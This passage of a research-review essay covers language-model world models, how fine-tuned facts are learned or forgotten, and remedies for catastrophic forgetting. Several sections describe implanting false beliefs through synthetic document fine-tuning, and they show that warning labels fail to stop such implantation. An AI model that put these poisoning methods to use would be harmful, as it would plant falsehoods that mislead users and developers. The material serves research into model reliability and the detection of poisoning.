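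*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the setup of the orbit experiment caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, so it has to learn the layout of space as well as the movement of planets. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this layout poorly and represented a circular orbit as a blurred cloud of points. Without reliable distances, it could hardly discover a law that depends on distance.

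They instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so it would learn to handle its own errors. With 100 past positions available, the network learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, which is closer to Kepler's geometry than to Newton's mechanics. When they limited it to the last two positions, probes found an almost exact representation of the force.

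This is good evidence that such networks can represent physical laws. But two positions are exactly what a Newtonian calculation needs, so the researchers had supplied an important part of the answer. They also gave every orbit the same central mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Because their evidence comes from probes, it doesn't show that the network would apply the law to a new task, which the original network had failed to do.

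The network that fitted ellipses also made more accurate long-range predictions than the one that represented forces, because its method was less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards accurate prediction may therefore favour a good description of familiar cases over the law that explains them.

### Chess against a hostile opponent

Balogh and Jelasity wanted a test that didn't depend on a probability threshold. They trained 24 networks on chess games, each with 86 million weights, and had a program play white against them. The program made only legal moves, and its strongest version chose those most likely to provoke an illegal reply. A network with a sound model of chess would never make an illegal move, whatever its opponent did.

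None of the 24 networks passed. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games, but the program could force most of the 24 into an illegal move in nearly every game. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in just under 40% of games that started with openings from its training data, and in 86% of games in which each side first made 30 random legal moves.

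Many of the networks also became extremely unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so these networks had probably learned something that depended on the length of the game.

The study also complicates the evidence from probes. In one version of the attack, the program chose moves that would make a probe misread the board. When the network trained on human games then made an illegal move, the move was also illegal according to the probe's reading of the board in about 80% of cases. The activations contained the correct information, but the network didn't use it. However, Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, and a network may have finished using the board by then. Their result is therefore compatible with the Othello-GPT experiment, which edited earlier layers.

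### Why accurate networks might be badly organised

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) offers one explanation of how a network can perform well without a coherent internal model. The paper compares small networks that produce the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Others learned to copy the finished picture through ordinary training.

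The bred and trained networks produced the same pictures in very different ways. Changing a single weight in a bred network could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far the skull's mouth was open. Similar changes in the trained networks tended to distort the picture in ways that had little to do with its parts.

The researchers say that the trained networks had a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, as when it draws each side of a symmetrical face separately. It is entangled if the same weights control features that should vary independently. The researchers hypothesise that large models have this defect too, and that it makes generalisation and continual learning harder.

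If the fractured entangled representation hypothesis is right, two of the worries about learning have a common cause. A developer would have to correct a fractured belief in several places, and changing an entangled one would disturb something else, possibly a value. But the direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture, which are very different from a language model that has learned from much of the internet. Until somebody tests the hypothesis at that scale, it should count for less than the experiments on maps and games.

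Different training might organise a network's representations better. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) train networks to predict several steps ahead. Training a network to predict only the next turn does little to make it represent two routes to the same crossing alike. When it must also predict later turns, training makes the representations of routes that continue in the same way more similar. On small street maps, the similarity between activations for trips with the same goal and the same next position rose from 0.22 to 0.32 when the network learned to predict four steps ahead.

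But this method can also teach a network to use streets that don't exist. In a simple example, one route goes from A to C to E, and another from B to D to E. Training to predict two steps ahead strengthened the connection from A to D because D also leads to E, although no route went from A to D. Zhong and colleagues therefore add penalties, including one that applies when the network's prediction of its own later activations differs from the actual ones. With these additions, the similarity rose to 0.38, but the representations of equivalent situations were still far from identical.

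### Small models, partial models and current systems

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on a single kind of data, so they may be a poor guide to the largest language models. A network trained only on taxi directions can succeed by predicting turns. A general model is also trained on guidebooks, news of road closures and discussions of the quickest way to the airport, and a single map would help with all of them. The results for random routes and synthetic Othello games support this objection, since broader coverage produced more coherent behaviour. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, larger datasets also reliably made the networks harder to defeat. A theorem shows that sufficiently general agents must have learned a world model, but it doesn't establish that any particular language model is general enough.

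General models have failed similar tests too. Besides the seating puzzles, Vafa and colleagues gave a version of the force task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which must have encountered Newton's law many times in training. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so a model that failed to recognise the problem might still have applied the law correctly if the prompt had named it. Developers have also released much more capable models since then, so neither test shows how coherent the best current systems are.

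Partial models may also be good enough. Most people get around their own cities with a mixture of local knowledge and rules of thumb.

This defence works better for a model with fixed weights than for one that has to keep learning. A patchwork of rules can cover the situations that were common in training, and a developer can test the model in most of them before release. But new information often matters because it reports a change that the training data doesn't reflect, such as a closed bridge or a hospital's new procedures. The patchwork networks did worst in situations like these.

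On current evidence, networks come closest to a coherent world model in small worlds with fixed rules, provided that their training covers unusual situations as well as common ones. Othello is the best example. General language models also seem to represent simple spatial relations in an orderly way, although the evidence that they reason with these representations is weak. Networks' models are much less coherent for street maps learned from efficient routes, chess positions far from ordinary play and the physical laws behind a set of observations. The seating puzzles suggest that general models in 2024 also reasoned about logic problems with little coherence, even when they gave the right answers.

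Present networks have partial world models, and a high score on familiar tasks is a bad guide to how far those models extend.

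## Whether new facts become something the model can reason with

A network with partial world models can still learn a new fact, but perhaps as little more than a link between certain words. Researchers check this by teaching a model a fact it couldn't have known, then asking it questions whose answers weren't in the training text. The results depend heavily on how the text presents the fact. A model can pass these tests and still become less reliable about things it knew before.

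### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about fictional people. One set put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and the model then named the person from the description 96.7% of the time. Another set put the name first, and the model gave the description from the name half the time. When a question reversed the order of the training text, accuracy fell to almost zero for both sets. After training on the statement that Daphne Barrington directed a certain work, the model was asked who directed it and assigned her name no higher probability than a random name from the data.

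The researchers tried larger models, 30 paraphrases of each statement and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of these helped. When GPT-4 had "A is B" in its context window, however, it easily inferred "B is A". So the model could make the inference, but training on the fact didn't make use of that ability.

The same gap seems to appear with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when the researchers gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals.

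Later work tied the curse to how developers train these models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned partly by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The networks then did far better on reversed questions. But this method gives a network practice in the missing direction, which is different from teaching it to work out the reverse for itself.

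Reversal is only the simplest consequence of a fact. If someone edits a model so that it gives Rome as the capital of France, it should also say that a new ambassador to France will work in Rome. Roi Cohen and colleagues called these further changes "ripple effects" in 2023, and tests from that period looked for simple logical implications of an edit. But a false fact doesn't always have clear implications. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues give the example of a world where gravity weakens with the cube of distance. A model could conclude that the Earth's year has a different length, or that some other mechanism keeps it the same. They therefore described the imagined world in detail before teaching it to a model.

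### Twenty facts, one after another

A model that learns on the job would receive facts one at a time, and each would go into weights that earlier facts had already changed. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) reproduced this on a small scale. They took the 4-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen3, trained a LoRA on one invented fact, merged it into the model, and then trained a LoRA for the next fact on the merged model. They did this twenty times.

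One of their invented facts concerned Zorvathine, a metal that melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. Most of the facts contradicted ordinary knowledge in this way, so the model could rarely guess the answers. The researchers wrote five types of question for each fact and kept them out of the training data:

| Type | What the question asks about Zorvathine | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | When it is solid and when it is liquid | It melts below −10 °C |
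| Paraphrase | What becomes of it in colder conditions than −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn a solid piece into liquid | Chill it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a cup made of it could hold liquid nitrogen | No, the cup would melt |
| Counterfactual | What cooling does to it, in contrast to other metals | It melts |

The composition question is harder because the model must combine the new fact with a fact it learned earlier, that liquid nitrogen is extremely cold.

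They graded each answer twice. The strict grade required the right conclusion, while the lenient grade also accepted an answer that stated the fact without using it. A model that answered the question about the cup by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passed the lenient grade but failed the strict one. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model recites a fact but fails to apply it.

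O'Neill and colleagues compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences, and contrasts with the common belief the fact contradicted. After training on one fact, the gap between lenient and strict accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points with repetition and 3 to 4 with varied examples. Eight times as much repetition didn't consistently improve the model's answers to the harder questions.

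Varied wording was enough to make the fact much more usable, even when the model never saw anyone apply it. The earlier varied examples included worked consequences, so the model may have learned the answers more or less directly. To check this, the researchers trained on 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it, and the gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4.

The difference grew as the facts accumulated. After the twentieth fact, a model trained on repeated statements gave strictly correct answers to 1% of the non-counterfactual questions about the other nineteen, compared with 46% for a model trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

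They also tried distillation, much like the self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed, with the fact in the teacher copy's prompt but not in the student's. The student retained 13% when it trained on the teacher's answers. When it trained on its own answers, it retained 27% or 31%, depending on how the researchers measured its distance from the teacher. Training on its own answers, known as on-policy training, helped, but ordinary fine-tuning on the varied examples did better than any of these forms of distillation.

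The model's ability to keep using a fact depended heavily on how it learned later facts, with no clear effect from how it had learned the fact itself. The researchers trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage. When the later facts came as repeated statements, the model answered 9.0% of questions about the first fact if it had learned that fact by repetition, and 7.8% if it had learned it from varied examples. When the later facts came with varied examples, those figures rose to 47.8% and 44.2%. A developer therefore can't protect an important fact just by teaching it well, because training on the next ten through repetition could still make it unusable.

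The model seems to have kept traces of facts it could no longer use, but responded with newer ones. The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases where repetition had left the model unable to answer any question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original rise in that statement's log-probability remained. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a fact the model had learned later. This evidence is indirect, since nobody recovered the lost answers from the network.

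Even with the better method, the average score on a small set of maths, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81% to 62% after the model learned twenty facts from varied examples. When the researchers put the learned facts in the prompt, the altered model answered 77% of the application and composition questions correctly, compared with about 46% from its weights alone.

The size of the update also confounds the comparison between repetition and variety. Repeating one sentence changed the weights more than training on varied examples for the same number of steps, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting, so some of the benefit of variety may come from the smaller update. Because the facts were deliberately absurd, the results may also be worse than they would be for news that fits what a model already knows.

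### Teaching a model to believe something

Synthetic document fine-tuning uses tens of thousands of documents, whereas O'Neill and colleagues used 24 examples per fact. The method starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the chosen belief is true, including background, supporting reasoning and likely consequences. A language model lists types of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes many of each and revises them. The researchers then train the target model on these texts as if they were ordinary pretraining data.

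Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Their main model was Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and compared the method with two others that need less computation. One put a persuasive case for the fact in the model's instructions. The other, mechanistic editing, finds the part of the network that links two concepts, such as France and Paris, and rewrites that link.

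The researchers call what they measured "belief depth", and they tested it in three ways. Their example of a model that thinks cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F shows how:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.
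- **Robustness** is whether the belief survives a challenge. They told the model that someone had just trained it on a falsehood, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
- **Internal representation** is whether the network represents the implanted claim as it represents true ones. They used probes for this.

Mechanistic editing did badly on all the tests, often changing one aspect of a fact but not the rest. A persuasive prompt made the model use the fact in indirectly related tasks, but the model often gave up the belief when challenged. Training on synthetic documents produced beliefs that affected related tasks and usually survived being challenged, and some models tried to persuade their opponent. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. For example, one reasoning model wrote that 350 °F was common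 advice but still settled on the implanted figure of 450 °F.

The method was mainly limited by how plausible the false claim was. It worked well for claims about recent events that could easily have gone otherwise, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour, and for false technical claims that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. It was much less reliable for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing the law, it correctly called the law false. The probability the original model gave a false claim predicted fairly well how effectively training would make the model believe it.

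Probing gave similar results. An ordinary probe for truth usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. The researchers then looked for any linear feature that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true ones implanted in the same way. They found one that caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. This probe may have picked up on the synthetic documents' unusually frequent use of words like "surprising", rather than on disbelief in the model.

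Variety mattered here as it did for Zorvathine. With 40,000 texts in each case, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as diverse documents on direct questions, but much worse on questions that required indirect reasoning. The results were almost the same whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. This means a model can learn a fact deeply without giving much weight to its source.

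### New facts in the wrong places

The opposite failure, in which a fact spreads to unrelated questions, is also common. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) calls this priming and introduces Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts that each end in one of twelve keywords. One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model was more likely to give vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

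Their priming score is the average change in the keyword's probability after the opening of some other sentence on the same theme:

priming = average of [P_after(keyword | opening) / P_before(keyword | opening)]

If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, that opening would contribute a score of 100. The effect was much weaker for openings about countries or jobs.

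The researchers could predict priming before training from the probability the model gave the keyword when it first read the text. Learning the text usually caused priming if that probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little if it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. The pattern was much weaker when the text was only in the context window. The cause remains unclear. Priming rose as PaLM 2 memorised the text, which suggested that memorisation might explain it, but the two did not rise together in Gemma or Llama.

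Sun and colleagues found two remedies. One rewrites the text to lead up to the surprising word through intermediate ideas, so that the word is less unexpected. This cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. The other discards the largest 8% of the weight changes, and it cut priming in PaLM 2 by 96%. With either remedy, the model still remembered the original text. Oddly, the model could best do without the largest changes, which the researchers describe as an accidental discovery.

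Learning new facts can also make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They first taught 2,000 of these people to a model with 1.5 billion weights. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions, using familiar people for three of the attributes and unfamiliar people for the fourth. When asked about that fourth attribute for people it had already learned, the model was less than half as accurate as one fine-tuned only on familiar people. Accuracy also fell on real facts from Wikidata.

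The total amount of new material mattered less than whether the training data also contained familiar facts of the same type. Without them, even a small number of unfamiliar facts did severe damage. If a hospital fine-tuned a model only on its new doctors' departments, the model might start giving the wrong departments for doctors who had been there for years.

Dang and colleagues traced much of this to attention, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next. After training on unfamiliar people, the model gave less attention to the name in the question and more to the words around it. When the researchers penalised changes in attention, the model made fewer mistakes. Errors also spread much more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks that were worded like the training questions but asked for something different, and by 6.7%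 on tasks that asked for the same thing in different words. A model that had integrated the new facts would be unlikely to show this pattern.

Their remedy was simply to end the training with a batch of familiar facts. When these made up a fifth of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same facts throughout the training worked less well. The final batch also helped with types of fact it didn't cover, so it seems to restore the habit of attending to names as well as refresh old knowledge.

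Training on falsehoods may also blur the distinction between true and false in general. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes training small Llama models on synthetic documents. A probe scored 40 plain statements from 0 to 1 by how true the 8-billion-weight model represented them to be. Before training, the average score for true statements was 0.88 higher than for false ones. Training on each of three falsehoods reduced this difference, to 0.78, 0.73 and 0.67. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations barely changed it. But training on maths problems, which weren't false, reduced it to 0.75, so unfamiliar text can have much the same effect as false text.

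### Warnings that have no effect

Labelling unreliable text may do little to limit such damage. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that it was false and intended to mislead a language model, and in another version they added a list of the specific errors. The notices weakened the model's belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others. The model easily detected the warning when the researchers put the same documents in its context window and asked whether they were trustworthy.

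Researchers have since found this effect, now called negation neglect, in much larger models. They trained the 397-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 on reports that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and on five other fabrications. Each document came with extensive warnings that the story was invented. Belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% that the same documents produced without warnings. Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference, and labelling a story as fiction didn't work either. When the researchers put the documents in the context window instead of training the model on them, the figure was 15.3%.

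The model did learn that Sheeran hadn't won when the negation was inside the claim itself, as in "did not win". Naming the real winner also helped, but only partly. Training seems to teach a model which words belong together within a sentence much more readily than what one sentence implies about the next.

Models learn from pretraining that Harry Potter is fictional, so the effect can't apply to everything they read. Ordinary text also discusses him as a character in books, which gives a model many separate reasons to treat the wizarding world as invented. If a company fine-tunes a model on its complaints archive with only a note saying that many of the complaints are unfounded, the model lacks that additional evidence and may treat the unfounded complaints as true.

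### Association and integration

Training a model on one repeated sentence usually teaches it only a narrow association. The model can complete the sentence, but it often can't reverse it, apply it or recall it after learning other facts. Training on thousands of diverse documents about a plausible fact can integrate that fact much more fully with the model's other knowledge. The strongest evidence is that models use such facts in calculations only distantly related to them, where memorised wording would help little.

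However, some of the reasoning in these successes took place outside the model being trained. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model works out what would follow from the fact, and the target model trains on those written conclusions. O'Neill and colleagues showed, using simple restatements, that a model can do some of this reasoning itself. But they asked only about the new fact and how to use it, so they didn't test whether the model had adjusted its other beliefs to fit.

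Revising old beliefs is the harder part of integration, and the direct evidence that models do it is mixed. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* also measured belief in statements that should become more likely if the implanted claim were true. In the 8-billion-weight model, only one of the three falsehoods, that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are, clearly shifted belief in related statements. Belief in some false baking instructions rose by 0.38 on the probe's scale, but belief in related statements didn't rise at all. The 3-billion-weight model shifted related beliefs in all three cases, but it also shifted unrelated ones, which looks more like indiscriminate change than inference. These results rest on only 20 statements of each kind, so they are weaker evidence than Slocum and colleagues' tests of a much larger model, but they do show that a model can firmly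 adopt a claim without adjusting related beliefs.

The inverse cube model is a borderline case. It had done more than memorise the new law, because it used the law to solve problems. But it still had the old physics, and which law it applied depended on the form of the question. It would seem to have integrated the new law if tested only on calculations, but not if tested only on criticism. To find out whether a model has really taken in a new safety procedure, a developer would have to ask about it in several unrelated ways and check that the model's older answers had not changed.

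## Why training on new data erases old abilities, and what limits the loss

In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the model that learned twenty invented facts lost nearly a quarter of its score on unrelated questions. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this kind of damage in 1989. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) noted that many people still thought it was inevitable in neural networks, and argued that it was not.

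Training a network on new data alone erases old abilities because the gradient is computed only from the loss on that data. Training therefore changes the weights that the old abilities depend on as freely as weights that hardly matter to them.

### One new fact in a network with two weights

Imagine a network with just two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its loss on everything it has learned so far is:

old loss = 5(w₁ − 1)² + 0.05w₂²

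Training has brought the weights to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, where this loss is zero. The old abilities are a hundred times more sensitive to w₁ than to w₂. A developer now wants to teach the network a new fact, which it gets right whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2.

Plain gradient descent minimizes only the loss on the new fact, for example (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The two weights contribute equally to the sum, so each step moves them by the same amount, and training ends at (1.5, 0.5). The network has learned the fact, but the old loss has risen from 0 to 1.26, almost entirely because w₁ changed. An update that left w₁ alone and moved w₂ to 1 would have fit the new fact just as well and raised the old loss to only 0.05.

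Now suppose the fact requires w₁ = 2. The old loss will then be at least 5 for any value of w₂. No step size or algorithm can prevent this, because the old and new material need different values of the same weight.

A network can therefore avoid forgetting only if its weights can change in a way that lets it learn the new material while hardly affecting the old. Large networks should have many ways to do this. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that many settings of the weights give the same performance, so a good solution to a new task probably exists near the solution to the old one. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that traced a model's performance on a task to as little as 0.01% of its weights.

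But a bigger network doesn't help when the new material contradicts the old. Training on chemistry could in principle leave a model's frankness unchanged, because a model can know chemistry and be frank. Training that rewards flattery conflicts with frankness, much as the fact that requires w₁ = 2 conflicts with what the network had already learned.

### Springs on the important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, took their remedy from the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow stronger and stay that way while it learns other things. When experimenters selectively erased the strengthened connections, the mouse lost the skill. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) imitates this by making the weights that matter most to an old task harder to change:

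loss = new loss + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how sharply the loss on the old task rises when that weight changes. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task.

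In the two-weight network, F is 10 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₂. With λ = 1, the penalty is exactly the old loss, and training ends near (1.01, 0.94), where the old loss is about 0.045. The sum of the weights is 1.95 rather than 2, so the network has learned nearly all of the new fact.

Springs of equal stiffness would not work because the two weights would still move equally, as they did without springs. To keep the old loss at 0.05, the weights would have to stop a fifth of the way to learning the new fact.

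The researchers found the same problem in a real network that they trained to recognise handwritten digits, then digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed way, then digits with a different shuffle, and so on. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as soon as it began the second. When every weight was held equally close to its old value, the network forgot less but couldn't learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. Earlier methods had coped with two shuffles at most.

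They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each game several times. The score for each game was capped at 1, which meant human level, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total never rose above 1 because the agent forgot each game while it learned the next. With EWC, it learned to play several games. The agent also had a component that recognised which game it was playing and a few weights reserved for each game, so the improvement was not due to EWC alone.

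EWC has two weaknesses that don't show up in the small example. Its penalty matches the old loss only near the old weights, and long training can move the weights far from there. The penalty also treats each weight separately, even though two weights can matter a lot together and very little alone.

### Rehearsal and LoRA

Rehearsal, also called replay, adds the old loss to the new one during training, so in the two-weight network it ends at the same point as EWC. In a real network it has the advantage of measuring the old loss directly, however far the weights have moved.

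The drawback is that developers must keep the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the store of examples must grow with the number of tasks. Lin and colleagues explain that the problem is harder for language models, because a developer has to preserve the results of several rounds of training, including pretraining and instruction following, and each needs its own examples. Chen and colleagues add that privacy rules may forbid a company from keeping the data. Some methods instead generate imitations of old examples, but these can preserve only what the generator reproduces.

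LoRA limits how many directions the weights can move in. This often reduces forgetting, but it doesn't select the harmless directions. In the two-weight network, an extreme version would allow movement along only one line. The old abilities would be almost safe if that line ran along w₂, but a diagonal line would allow the same damage as before. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models trained with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned models but also learned less. In their own experiment, which taught a model a thousand facts, LoRA reduced the model's score on unrelated questions by 71%, compared with 89% for full fine-tuning.

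### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

*RL's Razor* attributes forgetting to the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, a claim based on a comparison of two kinds of training. The researchers taught a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 to do maths, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. Some copies learned by imitating written answers, and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs.

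At the same accuracy on a new task, models trained by reinforcement learning had kept their scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while the scores of models trained by imitation had fallen considerably. When the new task was maths, even a small gain from imitation came with a sharp drop on the older benchmarks.

The source of the answers might matter because it affects how much the model changes. Suppose a model solves a certain problem correctly by algebra 30% of the time and correctly with a diagram 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. Reinforcement learning can drop the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their old proportions, so the model uses algebra 75% of the time and diagrams 25%. Its divergence from the old model, KL(new ‖ old), is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. If the model imitates a textbook that always uses diagrams, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or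 about 2.30. Both models now solve the problem every time, but the second has changed much more.

The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the successful model that is closest in this sense. They acknowledge that real neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

They then tested the idea on a much smaller network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so the network could succeed in many ways. They then measured how much it forgot about clothing. The retrained network's divergence from the old one, KL(old ‖ new), accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. In the language models the figure was 71%, which the researchers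 thought was lower because of noisy measurements.

The most convincing evidence comes from a variation on this experiment, in which the researchers worked out which correct labels for each picture would change the network least and trained it to imitate those. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Imitation is therefore not harmful in itself, and a developer who could find the right answers to imitate would not need a reward. On the chemistry task, removing the penalty for wrong answers from reinforcement learning made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from training the model on its own answers.

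These results count somewhat against EWC. The size of the changes to the weights, even when scaled by Fisher information, accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting in the small network. Some small changes did harm even though some large ones did none. It seems better to measure changes in a model's outputs than changes in its weights.

However, training on a model's own answers can make an answer more common only if the model already gives it sometimes. This works for a maths problem that the model solves one time in ten, but not for most new information. A model that has never encountered the name of a town's new mayor could answer a thousand times without producing it.

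### A model that teaches itself

Self-distillation fine-tuning avoids this limit by training a student copy of the model, which doesn't see the new information, to match a teacher copy that has it in context. Shenfeld and colleagues prompt the teacher to respond in its own words so that it doesn't just repeat the expert's answer or source text. After each step, they move the teacher's weights a small fraction of the way towards the student's. Keeping the teacher fixed gave worse results, and always matching it to the student made training unstable.

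The method depends on a teacher that is both competent and close to the original model. On a test of tool use, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with one. With the example, its divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same examples.

After training on chemistry questions, the model's scores were:

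| Training | Chemistry | Average of six older tests | Following instructions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 74.3 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 35.3 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 46.5 |

The repair trained the model further towards the original model's behaviour on general prompts. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. Self-distillation had the best average score, but its score for following instructions fell by 7.5 points, and gains in programming and common-sense reasoning only partly offset that loss.

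The researchers also trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated as soon as training on the next one began.

One test of learning new facts used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have seen before. After self-distillation, the model gave fully correct answers to 89% of questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it answered 98% correctly after self-distillation and 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. Continued pretraining on the articles produced only 9% fully correct answers.

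Distillation did much worse in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, but their facts were deliberately absurd, and they tested earlier facts after teaching later ones. I expect most of what a working model needs to learn to be more like news than like these facts, but corrections to old beliefs will matter too.

In self-distillation, the student sometimes begins an answer with "Based on the text..." even though it has no text, because its teacher had one. The researchers suppress this by ignoring the first few tokens during training, which they admit is a makeshift solution. Self-distillation also takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It works poorly for large changes in how a model works, such as teaching it to reason step by step when it didn't before, because it keeps the model close to the original.

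A model that already reasons at length may be a harder case. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines failures of related methods in such models, mostly on maths, but notes that Shenfeld and colleagues had a different aim. When they trained a reasoning model on medical answers that contained no written reasoning, self-distillation raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%.

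### Choosing which parts of the network to change

The methods above limit how much a model's behaviour changes. Lin and colleagues instead limit which weights can change. Unlike LoRA, their method selects weights that the old abilities seldom use. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up only a few dozen slots in each of four parallel searches, so most of the memory isn't used for any given answer.

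Updating every slot that a new fact activates still causes severe forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or other general work. The researchers therefore borrowed a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

score = (slot's share of lookups in the new batch) × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text, and b is how many of them use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 10% of the lookups for a new fact, but all 1,000 batches in the sample use it. Its score is zero because log(1,001/1,001) is zero. Another slot accounts for 4% of the lookups, but only nine batches use it, so it scores about 0.18. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main experiment) and freezes everything else.

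The model learned a thousand trivia facts, one at a time, from paraphrases of each. Its score on a separate set of general knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% for full fine-tuning and 71% for LoRA. Some of this advantage came from a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, but the researchers say their method also caused less forgetting when all three used the same optimiser.

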